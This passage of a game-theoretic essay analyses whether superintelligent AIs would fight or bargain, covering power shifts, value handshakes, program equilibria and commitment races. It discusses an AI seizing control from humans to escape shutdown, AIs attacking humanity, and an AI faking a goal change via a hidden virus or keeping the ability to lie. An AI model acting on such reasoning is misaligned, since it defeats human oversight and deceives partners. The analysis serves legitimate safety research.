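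Whether superintelligences would be in a similar position depends mostly on technology. A. Nobody assumes an enormous first-strike advantage, in which one attack destroys every copy of the rival before it can respond, but concedes in the same essay that backups might survive in hidden places and that an attacker might have to wait until it had found them all. If the rival could hit back from surviving copies, the attacker would gain much less from striking first. No one knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer wouldn't depend on the two agents' goals.

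### When one side is growing stronger

People often explain wars by saying that a declining power attacked before its rival became too strong. Fearon thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the rising power doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak and so should be willing to make concessions to keep the peace. Powell answers that the rising power may be unable to concede enough now, and that nobody can make it keep a promise to concede more later.

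Suppose A and B compete over 100 units a year for ten years. A war in any year destroys a fifth of each year's units from then on, and the winner takes the rest. A would win a war with probability 0.6 this year but only 0.2 in any later year.

1. War this year is worth 0.6 × 80 × 10 = 480 units to A and 320 to B. Both would prefer any ten-year deal that gave A between 480 and 680 of the 1,000 units.
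2. B can hand over at most 100 units this year, so A would need at least 380 from the other nine years.
3. By next year, war would be worth 0.8 × 80 × 9 = 576 units to B. B would rather fight than let A have more than 324 of the 900 units that remain.
4. A can therefore count on no more than 100 + 324 = 424 units from peace, so it attacks this year.

Both agents know the odds exactly, and many deals would suit them both. But B could sincerely promise A its 380 units and still have no reason to deliver them next year. It would help if B could slow its own growth, but A would have to be able to trust that commitment too.

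The shift has to be large and fast. If A's chance of winning instead fell in equal steps from 0.6 in the first year to 0.2 in the tenth, B could keep the peace by giving A 80 units in the first year and fewer each year after, because no single payment would have to make up for a large loss of power. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein cites a similar conclusion from Fearon's later work and infers that sudden jumps in AI capability may be among the most dangerous kinds of power shift.

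Sometimes the bargain itself causes the shift in power. Powell gives the example of the Golan Heights, high ground that would strengthen whichever side held it in the next dispute. Computing power is similar for AIs. If A hands over some data centres to satisfy B, B can use them to become more capable and then make a larger demand. If, as some argue, almost any goal gives an agent a use for computers, two AIs would probably be bargaining over sources of power most of the time. Powell finds that these disputes lead to war through the same large and rapid shifts, so handing over small amounts at a time could be safer than one large transfer.

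The Forum essay about paperclips and pencils applies a cruder version of this reasoning to weak AIs. It divides an AI's chance of defeating humanity by the effective number of rival AIs it would then have to beat. If the number of rivals grows faster than that chance, the AI does best to attack at once, even with a 1 per cent chance of success. But the model doesn't let the AI negotiate. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of winning the 80 units left after a war could expect only 0.8 units from fighting, so a stronger rival could prevent the attack by offering little more than that. Attacking makes sense only if nobody would make such an offer, or if the weak AI had good reason to think that nobody would keep to it.

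### Why the loser of a lottery may fight

Drawing lots won't prevent a war between agents that each want sole control if the loser would do better by fighting. Suppose A and B hold a draw that gives A a 60 per cent chance, and B loses. If B complies, it gets nothing, and A may well shut it down. If B fights, it has a 40 per cent chance of controlling the 80 units that a war would leave, which is worth 32 to it. So B fights, and A would do the same if it had lost. Both can see this beforehand, so neither has a reason to treat the draw as binding, and they are left with a war worth 48 to A and 32 to B. Clifton describes the same problem for two countries that draw lots for a holy site.

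Elimination makes matters worse because B is about to lose everything it wants anyway, so A has nothing left to threaten it with if it breaks the agreement. If the handover takes time, B will also be strongest at the start, before it has given up any of its defences. Like a declining power, it then has a strong reason to fight at once.

Agents that value partial shares can avoid the problem. A could keep 48 units and B 32, and they could draw lots for only the 20 units that a war would destroy. The loser would still have as much as it could expect from fighting. This does not help the agents that most need a lottery, those for which a partial share is worth nothing.

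### A dilemma that turns on one point

The Forum essay also has a payoff table for two AIs that could work together to defeat humanity and then fight each other. The numbers, which the essay presents as one possible example, appear to be each AI's percentage chance of winning in the end, with A's first.

| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

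If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. A does better by attacking in both cases, and so does B, so they end up with 20 each when they could have had 50 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only because attacking an AI that waits is worth 51, one point more than mutual waiting. If it were worth 49, neither AI would want to attack as long as it expected the other to wait. Mutual waiting and mutual attack would then both be equilibria, and the AIs could end up in the worse one, which Clifton calls settling on a bad equilibrium.

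A would still have to be very confident that B won't attack before it chose to wait. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B attacks. Attacking is worth 20*q* + 49(1 − *q*) to A, and waiting is worth 10*q* + 50(1 − *q*), so A should attack if *q* is greater than 1/11. This threshold rises quickly as the payoff from attacking alone falls.

| Payoff from attacking an AI that waits | A should attack if it puts the chance that B attacks |
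|---|---|
| 51 | at any level, even zero |
| 49 | above 1 in 11 |
| 45 | above 1 in 3 |
| 40 | above 1 in 2 |

A's choice also depends on how badly a surprise attack would hurt it. Suppose a lone attack is worth 49, but A has good backups, so waiting while B attacks leaves it with 19 instead of 10. A would then wait unless it thought B was more likely than not to attack.

A more basic problem with using this table to show that AIs must fight is that its payoffs already include a later war. The 50 that each AI gets from waiting is its chance of winning that war. Suppose the AIs expect to split 100 units equally if both wait, and that any war between them destroys a fifth of the total. If B waits, A gets 50 units by waiting and an expected 0.51 × 80 = 40.8 by attacking. A would attack only if it thought B was more than about 53 per cent likely to attack. The AIs might not trust each other to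 split the units, but that needs a separate argument.

### Fear without incompatible goals

The threshold of 1 in 11 applies to A's belief about what B will do, and B's choice depends on its belief about A. This creates a danger that the economist Thomas Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

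Small doubts can add up to a reason to attack. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is bent on attacking. That is below the threshold of 1 in 11, so A would wait. But if A also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a peaceful B is frightened enough of A to attack anyway, the total is 5 per cent plus 5 per cent of the remaining 95, or about 9.8 per cent. That is above the threshold, so A should attack. If B suspects that A reasons like this, B has more reason to attack too.

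The political scientist Robert Jervis is known for his work on a slower version, the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. If A builds defences that could also support an attack, B may respond by building its own, and each may mistake the other's caution for hostility. Fearon accepts that this can produce arms races but denies that it explains war by itself. A full explanation must also show why a state that foresees that its build-up will provoke an attack doesn't bargain instead or, if it doesn't foresee this, why the two sides couldn't have signalled their intentions. A first-strike advantage or private information can complete the explanation.

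This can happen even when the two AIs' goals are compatible. An AI that calculates digits of pi and one that counts sand might each have a use for only 30 of 100 units. If each could destroy the other, and each put the chance of an attack above its threshold, they could still fight, because each cares about what it would lose. Two AIs that both want paperclips made, and don't mind which of them does it, would have much less to fear.

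Incompatible goals make the fear of attack more reasonable, because B is then right to suspect that A would like to be rid of it. They could raise B's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to 20. How much this matters depends on the threshold at which striking first becomes worthwhile, which in turn depends on what each agent could gain from a surprise attack and how well it could survive one. Two maximisers with secure backups and little to gain from striking first could be less dangerous to each other than two AIs with modest goals, each able to destroy the other without warning.

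### Whether one hostile agent forces the rest to attack

In an essay, A. Nobody argues that a single hostile AGI would push all the others to strike first, even if 99 per cent of them preferred to cooperate and had found rigorous ways of making agreements. The essay calls the hostile AGI a "hunter-killer" and holds that some government or company is bound to build it.

The argument is unclear about whom the cooperative agents should attack. If they know which agent is the hunter, they have reason to attack it and to avoid fighting each other. Suppose A, B and a hunter have 100 units each, and a side's chance of winning is proportional to its resources. Together, A and B would beat the hunter with probability 200/300, or 67 per cent. If A fought B first, it would have an even chance of winning and would be left with 160 of their combined 200 units. It would then beat the hunter with probability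 160/260, so its overall chance of survival would be about 31 per cent. Allying with B first would give A a 33 per cent chance, even if B were certain to fight it on equal terms after the hunter's defeat. The Forum essay, which is nearly as pessimistic about cooperation, similarly predicts that whenever one AI comes close to winning, the others will join forces to stop it.

The argument is stronger if nobody can tell which agent is the hunter, because every agent is then a possible attacker and mutual fear can lead them to attack each other. But if 1 AGI in 100 is a hunter, any given stranger has a 1 per cent chance of being one, well below the 1 in 11 at which attacking becomes the better choice in the modified table. With ten other agents, the chance that at least one is a hunter rises to almost 10 per cent, which is a good reason to prepare for an attack. It is a much weaker reason to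 attack any particular agent, since that agent is still 99 per cent likely to be harmless and the attacker would look like the hunter to everyone else.

A. Nobody also says that the hunter must be the most advanced AGI of all to do its job. If it is strong enough to beat all the others combined, they lose whether or not they attack each other. If it isn't, they can beat it together. A. Nobody compares the situation to nuclear weapons, saying that one country's bomb forced others into an arms race. That is a reason to expect superintelligences to arm themselves against a hunter, but it doesn't show that they would have to use those arms on each other.

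Saklakov (2026) gives a more formal argument in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. The main model has one AI and one human authority. The AI earns a reward at every step, cares slightly less about each later step, and faces a fixed chance of shutdown while humans control it. It can remove that danger by seizing control, but it takes a one-off penalty for doing so. Saklakov defines the AI's confrontation incentive as what it expects from seizing control minus what it expects from staying cooperative. If the incentive is zero or more, humans who know this will try to shut the AI down first, and Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible. The paper's Multi-Agent Instability conjecture extends this to several AIs, proposing that if even one has an incentive of zero or more, the only equilibrium involves some conflict.

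Saklakov offers no proof of the conjecture and leaves the analysis of several AIs to future work. The model behind it also assumes that every attempt to seize control succeeds, which is a strange assumption for two superintelligences of similar strength. In Saklakov's main example, the AI values each step at 99 per cent of the one before and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step. Seizing control is then worth 99 steps' reward, minus any losses from the conflict, and cooperating is worth about 50. If the attempt succeeded only half the time and failure left the AI with nothing, seizing control would be worth 49.5 even without those losses, so cooperating would be better.

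The model also leaves out bargaining. The humans can trust the AI or attack it, but they can't offer it anything that would make cooperation worth more to it. Even if the conjecture is true, "some conflict" could mean that several AIs join forces to contain one aggressor. Establishing A. Nobody's war of all against all would require a much stronger result.

### Dangers that carry over from humans to a second AI

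Goldstein uses the bargaining model to ask whether humanity might go to war with AIs of roughly human-level power. He argues that three causes of war would be especially strong: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of natural limits on escalation. Some of his reasons depend on one side being human, so his argument only partly applies to two superintelligences.

Disagreement about the odds can close the bargaining range, just as a first-strike advantage can. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts A's chance at 0.45, A will want 60 of the 100 units and B will want 44, which is more than the total. Goldstein expects such disagreements between humans and AIs because the two have never fought a war, test scores are a poor measure of fighting ability, and AIs are hard to interpret and behave unpredictably in new situations. Most of this would also be true of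 a first war between two AIs, although they might be better than humans at understanding each other's designs. Other reasons for disagreement wouldn't apply. Two AIs wouldn't have to guess how weapons designed for human bodies would work on machines, or cope with an opponent that thinks far faster or slower than they do. They also wouldn't share the human assumption that an AI will always be a docile tool. Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs might analyse the same evidence differently and never agree. Two AIs trained by similar methods may be less likely to have that problem, but this is uncertain.

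Of the reasons humans and AIs might fight, shifts in power apply best to two AIs. Goldstein expects AIs to grow stronger through more data and computing power, new abilities that appear suddenly, and self-improvement. Between humans and AIs, power would fairly clearly shift toward the AIs. Between two AIs, only the difference in growth matters, so if both became twice as capable in the same month, the balance might hardly change. But either could be the next to improve suddenly, so both might have reason to fear falling behind. Goldstein suggests that humans and AIs would find it especially hard to compromise over an AI's right to improve itself, because any improvement they agreed to would also shift power. A and B would face the same problem if A asked B to stop improving.

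Goldstein's remaining cause is the absence of focal points, which are obvious limits that enemies can both keep to without a formal agreement. Armies have often stopped at rivers and borders, or held back nuclear weapons, because each side expected the other to do the same. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show it too. Goldstein fears that humans and AIs would have little to base that expectation on, since AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return.

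Two superintelligences would be more alike. Both would probably have data centres, chips and copies of themselves, so each could spare the same kinds of targets it wanted the other to spare. They would have no precedents to follow, but they could explicitly propose limits to each other. But focal points affect how destructive a war becomes more than whether it starts, and they would be of little use against an opening attack meant to destroy every copy of the other side.

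## Agreements that machines could make and states cannot

A state that gives up weapons or territory can't bind the other side's future leaders, and it can't open its own leaders' minds for inspection. In principle, one AI might be able to read another's code, and an AI that wanted others to trust its promises could rewrite itself so that it would keep them. Superintelligences might therefore overcome problems of commitment and private information in ways that states can't. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the value handshake, in which two AIs build or become one agent that serves both their goals in agreed proportions.

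### Merging instead of fighting

The idea came out of online discussions in which Wei Dai and Tim Freeman considered how two AIs with different goals could merge and trust the result. cousin_it, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, developed it further. The best-known version is a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a paperclip-making AI from Earth meets a thumbtack-making AI from the Andromeda Galaxy.

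For the paperclip maximiser A and the pencil maximiser B, a value handshake would go roughly like this:

1. A and B predict what a war would bring. They agree that A would win with probability 0.6 and that fighting would destroy 20 of the 100 units.
2. They design a successor that will make both paperclips and pencils, in proportions that reflect those odds.
3. They build the successor together, and each checks that it runs the code they agreed on.
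4. They transfer their resources to it, a little at a time.
5. When it controls everything, A and B shut down.

The third step reduces the risk of faked code. A could show B a harmless program while running a different one, but B has less reason to fear this from a machine it helped build. The last two steps guard against broken promises, because once the successor holds all 100 units, neither A nor B remains to grow stronger and demand a new deal. The successor can also put each material to its best use and face any third party as a single power.

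The arrangement is dangerous until the transfer is complete. An AI that expected to grow weaker in the meantime might attack rather than wait. A large first transfer would also tempt the recipient to keep it and fight. Small transfers made in turn reduce that temptation, and a successor that had become stronger than either parent could force both to complete the transfer.

Hidden copies are harder to deal with, because B could hand over everything A knew about and keep a backup elsewhere, ready to attack the successor later. So the backups that discourage surprise attacks between separate AIs also make a merger harder to trust.

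### Why a weighted sum can leave one side with nothing

A successor with a 60:40 mix of goals could end up making only paperclips. The obvious way to mix the goals is to have it maximise 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × pencils. If each unit of resources can become either one paperclip or one pencil, a unit adds 0.6 to the total as a paperclip and only 0.4 as a pencil, so the successor turns all 100 units into paperclips. B could expect 32 units from a war, so it would refuse to merge.

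Adjusting the weights doesn't solve this. The successor makes only paperclips if paperclips have the larger weight, and only pencils if pencils do. With equal weights, it has no reason to prefer one division to another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, recognises the general problem that a machine that chooses a Pareto-efficient outcome may still leave one side with less than it could get by walking away. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would be better for one side without being worse for the other, so giving everything to one side can be efficient.

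Several other rules would give both A and B more than they could expect from war.

| What the successor does | Paperclips | Pencils | Would both prefer it to war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × pencils | 100 | 0 | No |
| Divides the resources 60:40 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Holds a lottery, with a 60 per cent chance of making only paperclips | 60 on average | 40 on average | Yes |
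| Gives both the same gain over war | 58 | 42 | Yes |

A fixed division is the simplest agreement, but it wastes opportunities when some materials suit one goal better, as iron and carbon did in the earlier example. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two goals works well there, because any weight on paperclips between a third and two-thirds leads to all the iron becoming paperclips and all the carbon becoming pencils.

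The lottery suits agents for which a partial share is worth nothing. If A and B draw lots themselves, the loser may do better by fighting. They can avoid this by having the successor make the draw after both have shut down, when neither is left to fight. Critch's model includes such lotteries, in which the machine picks a policy at random at the start and never switches.

The mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war, which here makes those gains equal. The product is (*x* − 48)(68 − *x*), where *x* is A's share, and it is largest when *x* is 58. The rule gives each side a reason to exaggerate how well it would do in a war. If A could convince B that war was worth 54 units to A instead of 48, A's share would rise from 58 to 61. Critch acknowledges the same temptation and leaves it as an open problem.

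Another fix is to make the successor value each extra paperclip or pencil a little less than the one before. Critch suggests a small adjustment of this kind so that a machine can aim at a particular compromise. A larger adjustment requires carefully chosen weights. A successor that maximised 0.6 times the square root of the paperclips plus 0.4 times the square root of the pencils would make about 69 paperclips and 31 pencils, and B would still narrowly prefer war. Weights of about 55:45 would produce the 60:40 division.

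### Letting the weights follow the better predictor

Critch's main result concerns two parties that build a machine together but have different beliefs about the world. He proves that an efficient machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must change the weight it gives those interests as it makes observations. After each observation, it must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what was observed.

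Suppose A and B start with weights of 60:40, and A gives an event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. If the event happens, A's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and B's becomes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, a ratio of about 82:18. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is about 18:82. If three such events happened in a row, B would have only about 2 per cent of the weight.

B would agree to this because it expects to gain. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Giving it all to Alice if it looks red and all to Bob if it looks green is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each, by their own estimates, compared with 20 for splitting it. No machine that gives fixed weights to their utilities can do as well for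 both.

The same kind of bet would make the crude weighted sum acceptable to B. With the shifting weights above, the successor makes only paperclips if the event happens and only pencils if it doesn't. One of them will end up with nothing, but each thinks it will probably be the other. A therefore expects 90 paperclips and B expects 70 pencils, far more than either expects from war.

Bets could help even when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose, as in the earlier example where no division satisfied both, that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts A's at 0.45. If they could run a simulation that both trusted to identify the winner, and agreed to give that winner all 100 units, A would expect 75 units and B would expect 55, more than either expects from war. They would have to agree on the simulation, which might be nearly as hard as agreeing on the odds,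 and something would have to make the loser accept the result.

Critch also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account, which is a strong assumption between enemies. If B is confident because it has a secret weapon, A should revise its own estimate rather than bet against B. Critch suggests that one party might trade some of its weight for such information, but he doesn't work out how.

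### Changing a goal in order to bargain

An agent that could rewrite its own goal might not need a successor. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI facing other powerful agents would often have reason to rewrite its goal. The change must advance its old goal, which usually requires that the AI cares how other agents treat it and that they can at least partly observe its goal.

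Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can gain by changing its own goal because other agents may respond to the goal itself. If they responded only to behavior, A could presumably get just as many paperclips by acting as if it cared about pencils, without changing its goal. If B feared that A would take 60 units and later try to take the other 40, A could give itself an aversion to breaking the agreement that outweighs 40 paperclips. A would then keep the agreement because it wanted to, and would still do better by its old goal than if it had fought.

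An AI can change its goal as part of a bargain even if no argument would persuade it to. Miller and colleagues expect an AI with no serious rivals to leave its goal alone, one with a few powerful rivals to make some changes, and AIs in very harsh competition to end up with nearly identical goals, shaped mostly by the need to influence each other. Two superintelligences of similar strength would be in the middle case. Self-modification can also make compromise harder, because A could make itself refuse any share below 80 per cent to extract a better offer. Its refusal would then be a bargaining tactic and little evidence of its original goal.

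An agent that merges with another by modifying its own goals risks ending up working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that become allies by each valuing both objects equally. They then meet a stronger AI that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip by their new standards, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up working against paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that was bad by its original standards, but a partner would trust it less if that safeguard made it easy for it to stop valuing thumbtacks.

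The larger difficulty is deception, because A would do even better if it only appeared to change. It could hide a virus near its own code that would later restore the old goal, perhaps without its new self knowing. B would look for evidence that is hard to fake, and a reformed A would have to spend resources searching itself for such viruses. Miller and colleagues accept that this makes self-modification less useful.

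### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a model in which each player in a game submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing a move. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same. Tennenholtz showed that such an equilibrium can produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

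In the previous section's dilemma between two AIs, each gets 50 if both wait and 20 if both attack, while an AI that attacks a waiting rival gets 51. Suppose A and B both submit a program that waits if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Both wait and get 50. If B submitted a different program to try to get 51, A's program would attack and B would get at most 20, so B has no reason to switch.

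The arrangement is fragile because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would attack each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed agents that use mathematical proof instead of comparing text. In the simplest version, an agent cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such agents find these proofs even if their code differs, and an agent that always attacks can't exploit them.

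Simulation is another option. A program can cooperate with some small probability and otherwise simulate how the other program would respond to it and copy that response. Without that small probability, each program would simulate the other simulating it, and the chain would never end. If the probability were 1 per cent, the chain would run to about 100 levels on average. That takes little compute for short programs but may be impossible when each level contains a whole superintelligence. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* adds that programs relying on simulation can't reach every outcome available in Tennenholtz's model unless they share a source of random numbers.

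*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves the result behind Clifton's list of six causes of conflict. Two players can each choose a device, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer, that picks a move based on the other player's device. They can also decline to use one. For any such game with finitely many moves, a suitable set of devices can support every achievable pair of average payoffs, efficient or not, that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

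One of their examples resembles a war over an indivisible prize. Each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. No pair of moves gives both players more than 2. But the players' devices can jointly toss a fair coin to decide who relinquishes, so each player gets 5 on average, and the loser's device is already bound to relinquish.

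Conditional promises can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. They avoid the problem by having each device respond to the other device as written, rather than to the move it makes. They describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. The theorem therefore shows what A and B could achieve with suitable devices, but not whether they could build them.

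### Sharing secrets conditionally

Kalai and colleagues' theorem leaves out private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the approach to players who have it. The paper starts with two countries on the verge of war. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that both sides would have made concessions to avoid.

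DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals its owner's secrets only to a program that will use them as agreed. A strong country can then prove its strength to an opponent whose program is bound to offer a suitable deal and not to exploit any weakness the proof reveals. They prove that, with such programs, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player expects to get at least as much as it could secure without cooperating.

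In the earlier example where A didn't know whether B was weak or strong, A's best demand earned it 0.6 on average and led to war half the time. With conditional disclosure, A could bind itself to ask for 0.85 if B proved weak and 0.45 if B proved strong. A would get 0.65 on average, a weak B would get 0.15 instead of 0.1, and a strong B would get 0.55 instead of the 0.5 it expected from war.

These results require the players to share a source of random numbers, to read each other's commitments and to have secrets that they can prove but not falsify. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard, and say that neither human institutions nor today's AIs have the necessary abilities. They also point out that reading an agent's code might expose its secrets before it had agreed to share them. As one remedy, they suggest that the agents put copies of themselves in a sealed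 box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what the agreement allowed, and the box would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

Some agents would also prefer to stay opaque. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they aren't sure, they only raid the fields. Suppose the AI loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. If the AI can't lie, attackers will read its silence as weakness, and it will lose 50 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, it loses only 10. A superintelligence in that position might refuse a technology that made its statements believable.

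### Checking another machine

All these proposals assume that A can find out what program B is running and what that program will do. Reading the code helps less when the AI is a neural network, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values rather than on instructions written to be read. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained networks would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that an agent may change its code after the inspection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says that revealing source code may be impractical.

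*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to check whether an ordinary AI agent used the model it claimed to use. A verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input, with the same random seed, and compares the result with the original. Different models' outputs match in only about 6 per cent of characters, so a substitution is easy to detect. But the verifier must be able to run the model, and a superintelligence might not allow its rival to do that. Even if it did, the check would identify the model without showing how it would behave in a war.

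*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes putting the agent in a sealed environment, the Airlock, and requiring it to prove before each action that the action respects the contract. The contract can then be enforced without understanding the agent. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a trip. The AI may spend at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, it can't produce a valid proof, so the booking doesn't go through. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee, which it releases only when the AI proves that the job is done.

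Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even if the agent is malicious, because it can reach whatever the contract protects only through the Airlock, whose software both parties have checked. So far they have developed the method for one agent under one contract. A superintelligence with its own data centres and weapons wouldn't be confined like this. A and B might instead put some disputed computers under such a system, so that neither could use them without proving that it was keeping to the agreement. That could make a transfer of computing power less dangerous, but it wouldn't stop either from attacking the building that houses the computers.

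*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar tools for organisations whose AI agents deal with each other. They include binding commitments, such as contracts that run automatically, and ways to prove, for example, that an account has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. It also relies on arbitrators and cancellation periods when an agreement goes wrong, but notes that these work only at human speed. Two superintelligences would have no court above them and perhaps no time to appeal to one, so the technical safeguards would have to work without that support.

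### Racing to commit

A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Suppose B could fight so destructively that only 40 of the 100 units survived. B would normally have no reason to, since it would expect 0.4 × 40 = 16 units instead of the 32 from an ordinary war. But if B could bind itself to fight that way unless A accepted 25 units, A would have to choose between 25 units and an expected 0.6 × 40 = 24 from fighting. A would accept, although it would expect 48 from an ordinary war. Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers outcomes like this as well as fair ones.

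Simulating an opponent has a similar drawback. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible. Even a truthful commitment that contains no threat can be manipulative. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player always picks the move with the best worst case. Its opponent reveals what it will do later, which leads the cautious player to change its move and raises the opponent's payoff from 2 to 3.

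The bigger danger may be that both sides make demands at once. In the original contest, any share for A between 48 and 68 units is better for both than war. If A commits first to fight unless it gets at least 67, B does best to accept 33. If B commits first, it can demand 51 and leave A with 49. Each therefore wants to commit first, possibly before it has learned much about its opponent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has called this a commitment race. If each commits without knowing that the other has, their demands add up to 118 units and they fight. Miller and colleagues give a smaller example in which two agents each commit to demanding $80 out of $100, and both get nothing.

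Agents that can read each other's code can still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants choosing a time for a meeting. Each has a favourite slot, worth 3 to it and 1 to the other, and a third slot is worth 1 to both. If they don't agree, each gets nothing. Suppose each expects the other to submit a program that demands its own favourite but gives way to an opponent that will never budge. The best reply is a program that never budges. Both submit one, and the meeting doesn't take place, because neither program is written to use what it can read in the other's code.

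### Making a failed negotiation less costly

If A and B can't be sure of avoiding incompatible demands, they could try to make the consequences less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how both sides act that leaves neither worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory could instruct their representatives to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. Neither would have to soften its demands beforehand, because the lottery would replace only the fighting if those demands clashed.

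DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into programs that can renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands. If the result is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise they keep their original demands. The researchers show that, by its own estimates, an agent loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, provided it is certain that others won't treat it worse for being willing.

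The two still have to settle on an improvement, since A would prefer 68:32 and B would prefer 48:52. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list several outcomes it would accept, depending on what the other program offers. The programs then pick from the outcomes on both lists. Under further assumptions about what the agents believe, they prove that each agent can secure at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which for the two assistants is 1 each instead of nothing.

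The guarantee is much less useful to A and B. Giving all 100 units to B is efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff for A is zero. Even among the efficient divisions that both prefer to war, A's lowest payoff is 48 and B's is 32, which is what they expect from fighting. They could still agree on the lottery or another improvement, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they will. The guarantee is most useful when even the worst efficient deal is much better than conflict.

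Surrogate goals, an idea associated with the researcher Tobias Baumann, apply a similar approach to threats. An agent adopts a new goal that doesn't matter to its original one, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target the new goal instead. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents and visibly makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal by increasing the total number of paperclips.

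A surrogate goal works only if B believes that A's new aversion is real and finds it at least as useful a target as the old goal. A must also give in to threats against the surrogate about as readily as it would have to threats against paperclips. If it gave in less often, B would go back to threatening paperclips, and if it gave in more often, it would lose more resources to blackmail than before. A surrogate goal might protect A from a blackmailer, or from a spiteful agent that wants A to be dissatisfied. It wouldn't protect A if B were a pencil maximiser attacking to get A's resources, because B could turn those into pencils whatever A had made itself hate.

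## Coexistence without an agreement

A and B may be unable to build devices that make their promises believable, or may refuse each other's inspections. They could still leave each other alone if neither expected to gain by attacking. In the earlier case where surprise mattered most, both expected to gain by attacking first. A held 60 units and B held 40. War would leave 80 units, and attacking first gave A a 0.8 chance of winning them and B a 0.6 chance, so it was worth 64 units to A and 48 to B.

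Peace without a treaty requires the value of attacking to fall below 60 for A and below 40 for B. The threat of retaliation could make victory worth less, and strong defences could make victory less likely. If the two agents were far apart or needed different resources, each would have less use for what the other held.

### Making victory worth less

Suppose copies of either agent would survive an attack and could do enough damage to leave only 65 units for the winner. Attacking would then be worth 52 units to A and 39 to B, less than each already has. B is harder to deter because it starts with less. A would hold back if a war left fewer than 75 units, but B would hold back only if it left fewer than about 67.

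Spite makes deterrence much harder. Suppose B starts 20 units behind A and cares only about its position relative to A. A war that destroyed almost everything would leave the two nearly level, which B would prefer, so no amount of destruction would deter it.

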